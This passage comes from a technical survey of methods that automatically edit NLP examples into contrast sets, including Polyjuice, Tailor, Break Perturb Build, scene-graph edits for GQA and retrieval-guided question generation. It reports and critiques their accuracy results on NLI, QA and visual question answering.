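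Wu and colleagues therefore chose the patterns themselves. A program searched the NLI data for features such as prepositions and replaced them with blanks. "His surfboard is beneath him" became "His surfboard is ___ him", which Polyjuice completed with "next to". The final results depend on both the generator and human judgment about which words to change. Wu and colleagues give no scores for the pilot, so the size of each contribution is unknown. But the pilot suggests that fluent, varied edits may not be useful for training, even if a generator can make them easily.

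For NLI, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on 20,000 original examples plus 1,574 Polyjuice edits. The comparison model got 1,574 more originals instead. Accuracy was as follows (%, with the reported variation between runs):

| Test | More originals | Polyjuice edits |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.7 ± 0.4 | 85.3 ± 0.3 |
| SNLI pairs revised by Kaushik and colleagues' workers | 72.8 ± 0.3 | 73.6 ± 0.2 |
| Break, a challenge set on word meanings | 86.4 ± 1.5 | 89.1 ± 1.2 |
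| DNC, a challenge set | 54.5 ± 0.6 | 57.7 ± 0.3 |
| Naik and colleagues' stress tests | 65.1 ± 0.6 | 65.1 ± 0.2 |
| GLUE diagnostic set | 56.0 ± 0.8 | 57.5 ± 0.5 |

The clearest gain is 3.2 points on DNC, and accuracy on SNLI is unchanged within the margin of error. Accuracy on the stress tests, which include the appended negations described earlier, did not improve. The same number of human-written edits gave similar results overall, though accuracy on DNC rose less, to 55.8%.

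The question-pair classifier also improved on some tests. CheckList is a suite of small tests that each measure one ability. Training with 1,911 Polyjuice edits clearly lowered the classifier's error rate on 11 of CheckList's 27 tests for duplicate questions and raised it on two. On PAWS-QQP, a challenge set of question pairs that share most of their words, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 38.7%. Random guessing would score 50%, so the classifier still relied heavily on word overlap.

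Sentiment results were better on text unlike the training data. With 4,000 originals and 2,000 edits, accuracy rose from 88.9% to 90.7% on one set of Twitter messages and from 84.8% to 86.4% on another, while scores on several sets of reviews barely changed. The largest gain, from 86.5% to 89.7%, was on Kaushik and colleagues' revised reviews, but it should be given less weight because Polyjuice had been trained on those workers' edits.

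Adding more edits did not always help. Some scores fell when there were as many edits as originals, perhaps because the edits repeat so much of the originals' vocabulary.

### Finding errors with Polyjuice

An analyst can also use Polyjuice to find a model's errors. In one NLI example, the premise was "A woman is holding a baby by a window" and the hypothesis was "This woman is looking out the window." RoBERTa correctly predicted "neutral". Wu and colleagues then used Polyjuice to negate the hypothesis. RoBERTa still predicted "neutral" when the negated hypothesis used "is not looking", but predicted "contradiction" when it used "isn't looking" or "no woman is looking".

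To see whether this was a pattern, they generated negations for 895 pairs that RoBERTa had correctly classified as neutral. The difference between "not" and "n't" disappeared, and both changed the prediction to "contradiction" about 43% of the time. Replacing a determiner such as "the" or "a" with "no" did so in 92.8% of 180 cases.

Most of these changes should be errors. If a premise leaves a statement open, it also leaves the statement's negation open, so the answer should remain "neutral". There are exceptions, because replacing "the" with "no" does not always produce an exact negation ("No girls like it" is a stronger claim than "The girls don't like it"). Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the changed answers may be right but do not count them. Still, they found a more specific error than "the model is misled by negation", and an analyst who tried only "not" would have underestimated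 it.

The same approach showed that RoBERTa was not really counting. The test changed the number in hypotheses that followed from their premises. Each change should have made RoBERTa stop predicting "entailment", but its prediction changed in only 64.7% of cases. When the premise did not state the number explicitly, this fell to 30.2%. For example, given a premise about a boy and a girl looking in a shop window, RoBERTa accepted both "two kids" and "three kids".

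A small user study gives some support to the complaint that human editors overlook useful edits. Thirteen graduate students examined the duplicate-question classifier using scores for how important each word was to its answer. They mostly edited the highest-scoring words. They then predicted the classifier's answers to six new edits. On edits that a program had selected from Polyjuice's output for being surprising given the scores, they were wrong 45% of the time. In one of these, replacing "a friend" with "a woman" in "How do I help a friend who is in depression?" changed the classifier's answer from duplicate to not duplicate, although "friend" had a low importance score. However, the scores may have steered the students' choices, so the study does not show what they would have missed without the scores.

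### Tailor and semantic roles

Polyjuice's codes are broad. A user can request a "shuffle" and choose where the blanks go, but cannot directly specify that the person acting and the person acted on should swap roles. *Tailor* (Ross, Wu and colleagues, 2021) makes this possible by describing sentences in terms of semantic roles.

A semantic role is the part that a phrase plays in the event a verb describes. The sentence "In the operation room, the doctor comforted the athlete" has an agent (the doctor, who did the comforting), a patient (the athlete, who was comforted) and a location (the operation room). The doctor and the athlete keep their roles in "The athlete was comforted by the doctor", although the athlete is now the grammatical subject. Other roles include time, cause, manner and purpose.

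Tailor's input starts with a header of control codes, one for each phrase that may change. The verb's code gives its dictionary form, tense and voice (active or passive). Every other code gives the phrase's role, some keywords and how much of the phrase the keywords determine. "Complete" keywords are the entire phrase, "partial" keywords leave some words to the generator, and a "sparse" code can leave the wording open. The rest of the sentence follows the header, with blanks for the new text.

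One of Ross and colleagues' examples makes three changes to the sentence about the doctor:

1. An automatic parser identifies the verb and the roles.
2. The program keeps "the doctor" as fixed text and replaces the other phrases with blanks.
3. It edits the header as shown below.
4. The generator fills the blanks to match the new header.

| Phrase | Original code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| In the operation room | location: "in the operation room" | time, partial: "in" |
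| comforted | verb, active, past: "comfort" | verb, active, present: "comfort" |
| the athlete | patient, complete: "the athlete" | patient, partial: "the athlete" |

The result is "In the midst of the earthquake, the doctor is comforting the athlete panicking." The new header specified only a time phrase beginning with "in" and a longer description of the athlete, so the generator added the earthquake and the panic.

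Each change to the header is a separate operation, and users can combine them as they like. Applied singly to the same sentence, they include:

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| change the tense to present | In the operation room, the doctor comforts the athlete. |
| change the voice to passive | In the operation room, the athlete was comforted by the doctor. |
| swap agent and patient | In the operation room, the athlete comforted the doctor. |
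| delete the location | The doctor comforted the athlete. |
| make the location keywords partial | Under the dim light in the operation room, the doctor comforted the athlete. |

Ross and colleagues built Tailor by fine-tuning T5, a pretrained model that turns one text into another, on a corpus in which annotators had already marked the semantic roles. They trained it to reconstruct each sentence from its own header and blanks, so training does not need pairs of original and edited sentences. Editing happens only after training, when a user changes the header.

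The Tailor paper tests combined edits, such as moving a sentence to the future tense and making it active, on StylePTB, a benchmark of small changes in style. Without any further training, Tailor came closer to the reference sentences than a model trained only on the individual edits for eight of the nine combinations. It also beat models trained on the combinations themselves for five of the nine.

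### Unlikelihood training

A generator trained only to reconstruct sentences may not learn to follow an unusual header. If the header specifies that the athlete comforts the doctor, the generator may still write that the doctor comforted the athlete, because that is more likely in an operating room. Tailor therefore also uses unlikelihood training on headers paired with the wrong sentence, which lowers the probability of generating sentences that don't match their headers.

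Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, developed this method to stop language models from repeating themselves. When their model always chose the most probable next word, 43% of the short word sequences it wrote were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. Ordinary training raises the probability of the correct next word. Unlikelihood training also lowers the probability of chosen unwanted words:

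L_t = −log p(x_t | x_<t) − α Σ_{c∈C} log(1 − p(c | x_<t))

Here x_t is the correct word at position t, x_<t is the text before it, C is the set of unwanted words, and α is a weight. To discourage repetition, Welleck and colleagues filled C with the words that had already appeared, except the correct next word. With α = 1, an unwanted word with probability 0.9 adds 2.30 to the loss, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.1 adds 0.11.

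Ross and colleagues apply the same idea to whole sentences. They randomly change the roles, tense, voice or keywords in a correct header, so that most of it no longer matches the sentence. Training then lowers the probability of the sentence given the altered header. The final data has 223,000 matching examples and 541,000 mismatched ones.

To measure the effect, they ran the parser on the edited sentences and checked whether it found what the header had requested (figures in %):

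| Request | Ordinary training | With unlikelihood training |
|---|---|---|
| verb tense | 70.2 | 80.3 |
| verb voice | 76.1 | 81.6 |
| semantic role | 60.3 | 70.5 |
| keywords | 45.1 | 64.5 |

The absolute figures probably understate what Tailor can do, because the test changed headers at random and some requests were impossible. One of the researchers checked 98 phrases by hand and found that 14 had requirements no wording could meet. The parser also makes mistakes, and its results correlated only moderately (about 0.5) with the human judgments.

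In 12 of 300 test cases, Tailor produced a long string of unrelated word fragments, apparently as a side effect of unlikelihood training. The penalty makes certain sentences less probable without specifying which should become more probable, so Ross and colleagues suspect that the generator learned to shift some probability to gibberish. A filter can easily catch these outputs because the same fragments keep appearing.

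### Recreating contrast sets with Tailor

Ross and colleagues tried to reproduce four existing test sets by turning the sets' editing strategies into Tailor operations. Two of the researchers looked at edits of 100 original examples per task. They counted an original as a success if at least one edit changed the correct answer and was either fluent or needed only minor fixes.

| Dataset | Example of an edit | Edits inspected per original | Success rate |
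|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | replace "Deadpool" in the question with "his bride", from the passage | 1 | 82% |
| QA implication (questions on a passage) | ask who defended themselves, instead of how the Huguenots did | 1 | 81% |
| MATRES (order of events) | "would be watching" becomes "watched" | 1 | 71% |
| UD English (what a phrase modifies) | food "at all prices and styles" becomes food "at every turn" | up to 10 | 65% |

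The parsing figure is the weakest, even with ten tries, and it combines two very different results. Tailor succeeded 82% of the time when a phrase had to switch from modifying a noun to modifying the verb, but only 48% of the time in the other direction. Semantic roles attach to verbs, so a user can request "a location starting with 'at'" and usually get a phrase that modifies the verb. No code specifies which word a phrase modifies inside another phrase, so a request for sausages "with" something might give "sausages with bacon on them", as intended, or a phrase that modifies a different word.

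These rates measure how often Tailor gives an annotator usable output. A programmer has to write each strategy, but it can then run on any number of examples. This helps most with parsing, where editing by hand is especially slow. A person still has to reject the failures and confirm each new answer.

Models did at least as badly on Tailor's edits as on human ones. A T5 model scored 82.8% on the original BoolQ questions, 64.8% on the experts' contrast set and 64.7% on Tailor's. Its corresponding scores on MATRES were 70.3%, 49.4% and 42.3%. Ross and colleagues treat these scores only as a sanity check, since anyone can make a model score badly by testing it on one known weakness.

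### Swapping subjects and objects to repair NLI

Ross and colleagues also used Tailor to reduce models' reliance on the word-overlap shortcut that HANS tests. They followed the approach in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020). Min, McCoy and colleagues swapped the subject and object of MultiNLI hypotheses by rule, then used the original sentence as the premise and the swapped one as the hypothesis, with the label "neutral". Nobody checked the labels, and some were wrong. For example, "the buyer met the seller" entails "the seller met the buyer", but the pair would be labeled "neutral".

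Tailor can swap agents and patients in a wider range of sentences than Min and colleagues' program. From "A lady in shorts is riding a bike" it made "A bike is riding a lady in shorts." Ross and colleagues added 10,987 such pairs to SNLI's 549,367 training examples and fine-tuned RoBERTa 20 times on each version of the data. Average accuracy was as follows (%):

| Training data | SNLI | HANS, all | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed |
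|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 91.1 | 64.7 | 99.0 | 30.5 |
| with Min and colleagues' swaps | 91.0 | 67.5 | 95.8 | 39.2 |
| with Tailor's swaps | 91.1 | 70.5 | 81.3 | 59.7 |

Ross and colleagues conclude that the added pairs made RoBERTa rely less on word overlap. RoBERTa improved greatly on non-entailed pairs but got much worse at recognising entailed ones. In the added pairs, premise and hypothesis share nearly all their words and the label is always the same, so RoBERTa could easily have learned to answer "entailment" less often whenever the words overlap. Judging by the scores, its share of "entailment" answers on HANS fell from 84% to 61%, compared with a correct share of 50%.

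RoBERTa gained 29.2 points on non-entailed pairs and lost 17.7 on entailed pairs. If it had switched answers at random, the gain and loss would have been equal. The larger gain might mean that it became better at telling the two kinds of pair apart, but a change of threshold could have the same effect. Suppose the original model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.95 for entailed pairs and 0.7 for the others. Both are above 0.5, so it answers "entailment" every time. If training lowers both probabilities by 0.3, to 0.65 and 0.4, it gets every pair right, even though the gap between the two probabilities is unchanged.

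Signal detection theory can help separate these effects. It assumes that the model's scores for the two kinds of pair follow bell curves of equal width, and estimates the distance between the curves from the error rates. By this calculation, the distance shrank from 1.8 to 1.1 standard deviations, so a shift away from "entailment" could explain the entire gain. The estimate is rough because HANS mixes thirty kinds of sentence and an accuracy of 99.0% is too close to 100% to give a precise distance. RoBERTa's probabilities would allow a better estimate, but Ross and colleagues report only accuracies.

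Min and colleagues break down their results by sentence type for BERT trained on MultiNLI with 1,215 swapped pairs. The table shows accuracy (%) on four sentence types before and after adding the swaps. The last column is the average of the other two.

| Sentences with | Not entailed | Entailed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| prepositional phrases | 41 → 89 | 100 → 86 | 71 → 88 |
| relative clauses | 33 → 83 | 99 → 89 | 66 → 86 |
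| conjunctions | 45 → 81 | 83 → 66 | 64 → 74 |
| passives | 1 → 13 | 100 → 67 | 51 → 40 |

None of these sentence types was in the added data, so BERT generalized beyond that data. Min and colleagues think BERT already represented sentence structure and needed only a few examples to start using it for NLI. However, it ended up performing worse than chance on passives. It may have learned that swapping two nouns breaks entailment, which would lead it to wrongly predict that "The authors were supported by the tourists" does not entail "The tourists supported the authors."

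This new shortcut can't explain all of the improvement, because BERT also improved on non-entailed pairs whose nouns keep their order, such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists". The most plausible explanation is that BERT both uses sentence structure better and answers "entailment" less often in general.

One of Min and colleagues' variants added about 400 pairs, roughly half of them swaps and the rest passives, some entailed and some not. With these, BERT got 92% of entailed pairs and 64% of non-entailed pairs right on the word-overlap part of HANS. With the same number of pairs but only swaps, it got 77% and 71%. Including overlapping pairs that are entailed seems to prevent much of the loss, while slightly lowering accuracy on non-entailed pairs.

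Later models largely stopped making this error on the simplest HANS sentences. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023), T5-11B, a much larger model, scored about 99% on the word-overlap part after training on SNLI, one of the paper's most favourable results.

### What each generator can express

Polyjuice is useful for exploration because it can suggest edits that the user has not thought of. Its training covers varied changes of meaning, including new quantities and replaced phrases. However, it processes one sentence at a time without the rest of the example, so it can miss edits that depend on a premise or a passage. Users also cannot make a precise request with its eight codes, such as "put this sentence in the future tense".

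Tailor suits edits that the user can already describe. It can change tense, swap roles, bring in a phrase from a passage, and combine several changes in one step. It needs a parser that identifies the roles correctly, and the one Ross and colleagues used scored 86.5 out of 100 on a standard test, so some edits start from a faulty analysis. As the parsing edits showed, Tailor mostly cannot change relations inside a phrase. Ross and colleagues also left out several StylePTB edits that do not correspond to semantic roles, such as emphasising an adjective or adding a given word anywhere in the sentence.

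Ross and colleagues tested Tailor only in English. This was still typical of the field years later. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) observes that Polyjuice and several of its successors, including some built on large language models, were also tested only in English.

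## Editing the reasoning steps behind a question

*Break, Perturb, Build* (Geva, Wolfson and Berant, 2021) changes a question by editing a list of the steps needed to answer it. A rule changes one step, and a language model then writes a question to match the new list. This kind of edit can turn "Which gallery was founded first?" into "How many years after the first gallery did the second one open?", which needs the same two dates but a different calculation and a different sentence. Asai and Hajishirzi's antonym rule can't make that change because it only replaces a word with its opposite, such as "first" with "last".

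### From a question to a list of steps

The list is called a question decomposition. Wolfson, Geva and colleagues (2020), in *Break It Down*, designed the format and paid crowd workers to decompose 83,978 questions from ten datasets about texts, images and databases. Each step is a short English phrase that performs one of 13 operations, such as selecting a set of things, filtering it, counting it or comparing two results. A step can refer to an earlier result by its number. For example, "How many touchdowns were scored overall?" becomes "return touchdowns" and "return the number of #1". In a check of the workers' decompositions, 97.4% were correct.

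For questions about a text passage, Wolfson and colleagues also collected a coarser version that keeps long phrases together, because every extra step gives a reading model another chance to make a mistake. Break, Perturb, Build (BPB) uses the coarser version. One of its examples goes as follows:

1. A language model splits the question "Which gallery was founded first, Hughes-Donahue Gallery or Art Euphoric?" into three steps: (1) when was Hughes-Donahue Gallery founded; (2) when was Art Euphoric founded; (3) which was first of #1, #2.
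2. A rule replaces the third step with "the difference of #1 and #2".
3. A second language model turns the edited steps into "How many years after Hughes-Donahue Gallery was founded was Art Euphoric founded?"
4. The program computes the new answer. If the passage gives the years 1998 and 2005, the answer is 7.

Both language models are versions of BART, a pretrained model that turns one text into another. Geva and colleagues fine-tuned them on the same set of about 23,800 pairs of questions and decompositions, one to turn questions into decompositions and the other to do the reverse. Because the edited steps can be unlike anything in those pairs, the researchers also trained the model that writes questions on another 4,315 pairs made with simple text patterns.

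The third step of the example, "the difference of #1 and #2", does not specify which gallery came first, so the question writer has to choose an order. If Art Euphoric is the older gallery, the new question has no sensible answer.

### Six rules

BPB has six rules for editing the steps. The questions in the table are lightly shortened.

| Rule | Change to the steps | Original question | New question |
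|---|---|---|---|
| AppendBool | compare a numerical answer with another number | How many teams did the league start with? | Did the league start with more than two teams? |
| ChangeLast | change the type of the last step | Which gallery was founded first? | How many years after the first gallery was the second founded? |
| ReplaceArith | swap addition and subtraction | How many more native speakers does Hindi have than Kannada? | How many native speakers do Hindi and Kannada have in total? |
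| ReplaceBool | change "both are true" to "both are false" | Are Verdi and Thomas both opera composers? | Are neither Verdi nor Thomas opera composers? |
| ReplaceComp | swap highest and lowest | Which singer is younger, Manson or Kerr? | Which singer is older, Manson or Kerr? |
| PruneStep | remove a step | How many adults live in Cunter, excluding seniors? | How many adults live in Cunter? |

ReplaceComp works much like the antonym rule. The others go further, and PruneStep is the most useful for diagnosing why a model fails, because it tests part of the original reasoning on its own. All of them are of little use for questions with only one step, such as "Where was Barack Obama born?"

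### Computing the new answer

For four of the rules, the program can often derive the new answer directly. With AppendBool, it compares the original answer with the number it added to the question. If a league started with 12 teams, the answer to "Did it start with more than ten teams?" is yes. With ReplaceComp, as with the antonym rule, the new answer is the other candidate.

ReplaceBool works only when the original answer is yes. If two plants both include tree-like species, then "neither does" is false. If the original answer is no, one of the plants may still include them, so the original answer does not determine the new one.

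ReplaceArith has to search the passage for the numbers that produced the original answer. Suppose a question asks how many more people speak one language than another, and the answer is 24. The program looks for two numbers that differ by 24, finds 60 and 36, and returns their sum, 96. It discards the example if more than one pair fits. It also discards the example if the original answer is below 10, because such an answer may come from counting rather than arithmetic.

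When no direct rule applies, the program works through the edited steps one at a time. A RoBERTa model trained on SQuAD and BoolQ, two datasets of mostly simple questions, finds facts in the passage, and ordinary code does the arithmetic and comparisons. The program inserts each result wherever a later step refers to it by number. It discards an example when a result has the wrong type, such as a name where the next step needs a number, or when the final answer is longer than eight words.

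This is a partial way around the circularity that Gardner and colleagues described, because the reading model only has to answer steps that are easier than the whole question. It can still get a step wrong, and *When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?* (2022) points out that the Break data doesn't include correct answers to check the intermediate steps against. The reading model helped produce 5.8% of the answers for DROP, the dataset of arithmetic questions on a passage, and 61.8% for HotpotQA. It helped produce 22.5% for IIRC, whose questions need information from outside the main passage.

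### Answer constraints

Sometimes the program can't find the answer but can still rule some answers out. For example, the total number of Hindi and Kannada speakers can't be smaller than the difference between the two groups' sizes, so a model that gives a smaller total must be wrong. Geva and colleagues call such conditions answer constraints. The four constraints are that the answer must be a number, must be yes or no, must be at least the original answer, or must be at most the original answer.

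DROP yielded 3,323 constraints, of which 2,398 require only that the answer be a number. Most apply to originals that already had edited examples, but 8.9% apply to originals that had none. Satisfying a constraint is weak evidence that an answer is correct, because "at least 24" accepts both 25 and 25 million. Still, the results suggest that UnifiedQA, a version of T5 trained on many question-answering datasets, is biased towards small numbers, since it satisfied 83% of the "at most" constraints on DROP but only 67.4% of the "at least" ones.

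### How many examples are right

BPB produced 61,231 examples from DROP's development set, 8,488 from HotpotQA's and 2,450 from IIRC's. These cover 63.5%, 70.2% and 45.1% of the original questions. The IIRC percentage is the best guide to coverage on a new dataset, because neither language model was trained on decompositions of IIRC questions.

Three crowd workers checked each example in a sample, and a majority accepted 85% of the DROP examples, 89% of the HotpotQA ones and 90.3% of the IIRC ones. The rules differ a great deal:

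| Rule | DROP examples | Valid, DROP (%) | Valid, HotpotQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppendBool | 56,205 | 97.2 | 98 |
| PruneStep | 3,425 | 82.4 | 85.8 |
| ReplaceComp | 1,126 | 90.2 | 88.5 |
| ReplaceArith | 390 | 79.6 | none made |
| ChangeLast | 85 | 55.1 | 84.5 |
| ReplaceBool | 0 | none made | 97.6 |

AppendBool accounts for 92% of the DROP examples because it applies to any question with a numerical answer and can add many comparisons to each. The 85% figure comes from a sample that deliberately included more of the rarer edits. Weighting each rule by how often it occurs gives an estimate of about 96% correct for the whole DROP set, but only 83% for the 5,026 examples from the other rules, which change the reasoning most.

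ChangeLast on DROP is the worst case, with barely half its examples valid. One reason may be the missing order of events, as in the gallery example. Across BPB as a whole, most faults probably arise after decomposition, when BPB edits the steps, writes the question or computes the answer. When Geva and colleagues inspected the decompositions behind rejected DROP examples, 82.0% were correct, compared with 89.5% for accepted ones.

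Checking an example took a worker a median of 31 seconds, which Geva and colleagues describe as roughly ten times faster than writing one by hand. That ratio looks too high for DROP. Gardner and colleagues' three annotators wrote and validated 947 DROP examples in about 16 hours, or one minute per example (three minutes if each annotator worked 16 hours), while three checks of 31 seconds take about a minute and a half. The main time saving comes from skipping the checks, so it matters how much harm the faulty examples do.

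### Testing models on the edited questions

Geva and colleagues tested three models. TASE is a RoBERTa model with separate components for extracting phrases, adding and subtracting numbers, and counting. READER is a BERT model trained on HotpotQA. The third is UnifiedQA, further trained on each dataset in turn.

All of the models did worse on the generated examples. TASE's F1 on DROP fell from 83.5 to 54.8, and READER's on HotpotQA fell from 82.2 to 49.9. DROP has no yes/no questions, so TASE could not be expected to answer the AppendBool examples, and its score excludes them. That leaves about 5,000 examples from the large DROP set, two thirds of them from PruneStep.

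Some of the fall comes from faulty examples. To find out how much, Geva and colleagues compared the examples that workers had accepted with an unchecked sample containing the same mix of rules:

| Test for TASE on DROP | F1 |
|---|---|
| original development set | 83.5 |
| accepted examples only | 65.9 |
| unchecked examples, same mix of rules | 57.3 |
| all generated examples | 54.8 |

Of the 28.7-point fall, 2.5 points come from the mix of rules and 8.6 from including unchecked examples, which leaves 17.6 points. Geva and colleagues conclude that unchecked sets are good enough for testing models. That is reasonable if the aim is to learn whether TASE has a problem, but the unchecked set makes the problem look over 50% larger than it is.

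The results for individual rules are more informative than the total. TASE lost almost 50 points on PruneStep, so it often answered a question correctly and then failed on a simpler one that required only some of the same steps. This suggests that it had not been using those steps to reach the original answers. UnifiedQA did not have this problem with PruneStep but scored close to zero on DROP's ReplaceArith questions. READER lost 80 to 90 points on the yes/no questions from AppendBool and ReplaceBool. Yes/no questions make up less than a tenth of HotpotQA, so some of READER's failures may be due to unfamiliarity with the format rather than a lack of reasoning.

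### Retraining on the edited questions

Geva and colleagues then ran BPB on the training sets and retrained the models on the original and edited questions together. They capped the number of edited questions from each rule at 3%, 5% or 10% of the original training set's size, so that AppendBool would not dominate. The table shows F1 and consistency (%) before and after retraining.

| Model | Dataset | Development set | Generated set | Consistency |
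|---|---|---|---|---|
| TASE | DROP | 83.5 → 83.7 | 54.8 → 66.5 | 35.7 → 48.9 |
| TASE | IIRC | 69.9 → 68.8 | 33.7 → 72.4 | 24.3 → 48.2 |
| READER | HotpotQA | 82.2 → 82.7 | 49.9 → 81.9 | 43.1 → 56.4 |
| UnifiedQA | DROP | 33.9 → 32.9 | 8.1 → 10.5 | 5.1 → 9.6 |
| UnifiedQA | HotpotQA | 74.7 → 74.1 | 61.9 → 62.3 | 40.2 → 41.6 |
| UnifiedQA | IIRC | 50.2 → 51.7 | 20.4 → 40.8 | 28.6 → 32.1 |

TASE and READER improved greatly on the generated sets, and no development score changed by more than 1.5 points. UnifiedQA gained much less in consistency. Geva and colleagues suspect that it had less to learn from the edits because it had already trained on many datasets. The gains are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose among the three caps by their scores on the same generated set.

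Retraining made the models much better at BPB's edits of DROP, but it did not significantly change their average scores on the DROP contrast set that Gardner and colleagues' experts wrote by hand. TASE went from 60.4 to 61.1 and UnifiedQA from 30 to 29.6.

BPB's edits overlap very little with the experts' edits to DROP. Gardner and colleagues sorted 100 of their DROP edits into three groups. In 38% they added reasoning steps to the question, in 37% they reversed part of its meaning ("shortest" to "longest", or "how many countries" to "which countries"), and in 25% they changed the order of events, sometimes by rewriting the passage or its dates. BPB never changes the passage. Its only rule for adding a step produces yes/no questions, which DROP doesn't have, and PruneStep removes steps, whereas the experts added them. The clearest match is between ReplaceComp and some of the edits that reverse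 meaning.

The average could also hide a real but narrow improvement. If TASE had gained two points on reversed meanings and nothing elsewhere, its total would have risen by about 0.7, as it did. Scores for each group would show whether this happened, but Geva and colleagues give only the total. UnifiedQA's result adds little evidence, since it scores 33.9 on ordinary DROP questions and has hardly learned the task.

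The experiment is good evidence that a large gain on generated edits doesn't necessarily carry over to other edits, even within one dataset. It doesn't show whether TASE learned the edited skills properly and the experts tested different ones, or whether TASE learned patterns that only work on BPB's questions.

### Writing new passages for old questions

The experiment also does not show that training data built from decompositions must fail on the experts' set. In *Teaching Broad Reasoning Skills for Multi-Step QA by Generating Hard Contexts*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022) left most of the questions unchanged and used the steps to write new passages.

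If a passage mentions no other player or quarter, a model can answer how many touchdowns Edward threw in the first quarter by counting all the touchdowns. The program therefore invents a passage that uses three-letter strings as the names of touchdowns. Edward's are ABC, DXE, FGH and PQR, and the first-quarter ones include ABC, DXE, MNF and IOU. Only ABC and DXE are in both lists, so the answer is 2, and a model that ignores either condition will get 4 or more. The passage also includes facts about Tom and the second quarter, so that a very similar question has a different answer.

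The resulting dataset has 525,000 questions covering about 900 patterns of reasoning. Without balancing, the ten most common patterns would have made up 70% of the data; the program reduced this to 4%. Trivedi and colleagues trained models on this data first and on DROP afterwards. They used the BPB examples that workers had accepted, without the yes/no questions. The F1 scores, without and with the extra training, were:

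| Model | DROP test | Experts' contrast set | BPB set |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large | 73.3 → 80.7 | 53.7 → 61.8 | 51.5 → 59.3 |
| T5-large | 77.1 → 81.1 | 53.4 → 60.1 | 56.4 → 63.2 |
| T5-3B | 82.1 → 86.5 | 61.8 → 66.8 | 63.6 → 69.7 |

All three models improved on the experts' set, where BPB's edits had made almost no difference. But they improved nearly as much on the ordinary test, so most of the gain seems to come from general improvement on DROP. The gap between the two scores narrowed by only 0.6 to 2.7 points. The comparison with BPB is also imprecise, because the models and the amounts of data differ. The most direct evidence that variety matters comes from T5-large, where balancing the patterns added 1.7 to 2.8 points on the two contrast sets.

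### Editing questions about images

BPB's weak point is the reading model, which has to find facts in ordinary text. If the facts are already structured, a program can look them up. *Automatic Generation of Contrast Sets from Scene Graphs* (Bitton, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2021) does this for GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs. Each GQA image comes with a scene graph, which lists the objects in the image, their attributes and their relative positions.

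In one image there is a fence near a puddle, and the question "Is there a fence near the puddle?" has the answer yes. The program makes the edit in four steps:

1. It matches the question to the template "Is there X near the Y?", with X = fence and Y = puddle.
2. It picks another object, such as a wall.
3. It confirms that the scene graph contains no wall.
4. It writes "Is there a wall near the puddle?" with the answer no.

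The six templates cover colours, left and right, nearness, and questions of the form "Do you see X or Y?" The program made up to five edits per question, producing about 29,000 new validation questions. The whole process, including generating the training data, took less than a day on a laptop.

Crowd workers answered 72.3% of a sample of edited questions correctly, compared with 76.6% of the originals. Bitton and colleagues attribute most of the difference to errors in the scene graphs. The answers are derived deterministically from these graphs, so an answer can be wrong if the graph omits an object visible in the photograph, such as a couch.

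They tested two of the best GQA models available at the time, MAC and LXMERT, before and after adding about 80,000 edited questions to the 943,000 in the training set. Accuracy was as follows (%):

| Model | Training data | Original questions | Edited questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | original | 64.9 | 51.5 |
| MAC | with edits | 64.4 | 68.4 |
| LXMERT | original | 83.9 | 67.2 |
| LXMERT | with edits | 82.6 | 77.2 |

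MAC did worst on the template that swaps "left" and "right", as in "Is the boy to the right of the man?" It answered 71% of the original questions correctly and 38% of the edited versions. A model that ignored the direction would give the same answer both times, so it would get the edited version right only when it got the original wrong. For MAC that would be 29% of the time, not far below its actual 38%. LXMERT scored 93% and 55% on the same template, so it used the direction in many cases but not all.

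LXMERT's consistency fell from 63.4% with one edited question per original to 51.1% with up to three and 46.1% with up to five, while its accuracy on the edited questions stayed at 66% to 67%.

Bitton and colleagues repeated the experiment with as many original questions removed as edited ones added. The results were very similar, so the gains from retraining did not come just from having more data. Geva and colleagues report no such control. However, the GQA test questions come from the same six templates as the added training questions, and there was no hand-made set to compare them with. Models can also answer some edited questions without all the intended reasoning. Since the photograph contains no wall, a model can answer the question about the wall and the puddle without working out what is near the puddle.

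Bitton and colleagues' program needs a detailed human-written description of every image. BPB works without a description of the passage, but some of its answers are wrong as a result. Its first three steps use only the question, so they would also work for images or tables if something else supplied the answers.

The same choice arises in later work on mathematical and causal problems. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) represents some problems as Python code, changes a value such as the probability of an event, and runs the code to get the new answer. In *DéjàQ* (2026), a language model changes the structure of a maths problem and then solves the new version step by step. This allows edits that nobody has written code for, but the model may get the new answer wrong.

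## Retrieval and large language models as editors

Polyjuice offers eight control codes, and Break, Perturb, Build has six rules. An edit outside those lists needs new code or training data. From 2021 on, researchers looked for more varied edits by retrieving existing text with a search system and by giving written instructions to large language models.

### Finding the answer before writing the question

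It is easy to spoil a factual question with a small edit. "Who captained the club in 2050?" is only a phrase away from a sensible question but has no answer. Paranjape, Lamm and Tenney (2021), in *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA*, avoid this by finding a new answer first and then writing a question to fit it. Their method is called Retrieve-Generate-Filter (RGF). For "Who is the captain of the Richmond Football Club?", where the answer is Trent Cotchin, it works as follows:

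1. A question-answering system called REALM searches Wikipedia and returns a ranked list of passages, each with a candidate answer. The program keeps the wrong answers, which include Jeff Hogg and Steve Morris.
2. A T5 model receives each passage with the wrong answer marked, and writes questions that this answer would fit. For Hogg it writes "Who captained the team in 1994", and for Morris "Who captained the reserve team in the VFL league".
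3. Six reading models answer each new question from its passage. The program keeps the question if at least five of them give the marked answer.
4. From the questions that remain, the program picks the one that differs from the original by the fewest words.

REALM's mistakes are useful because they are near misses. Hogg is a wrong answer only because the original question is about the present. Nobody had to write into the program that captains change over time or that a club can have several teams.

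Because the answer comes first, the program doesn't need to determine how an edit changed it. The question can still be a bad fit. Paranjape and colleagues checked samples of 100 examples by hand and found that 30% were faulty before the third step and 25% after it.

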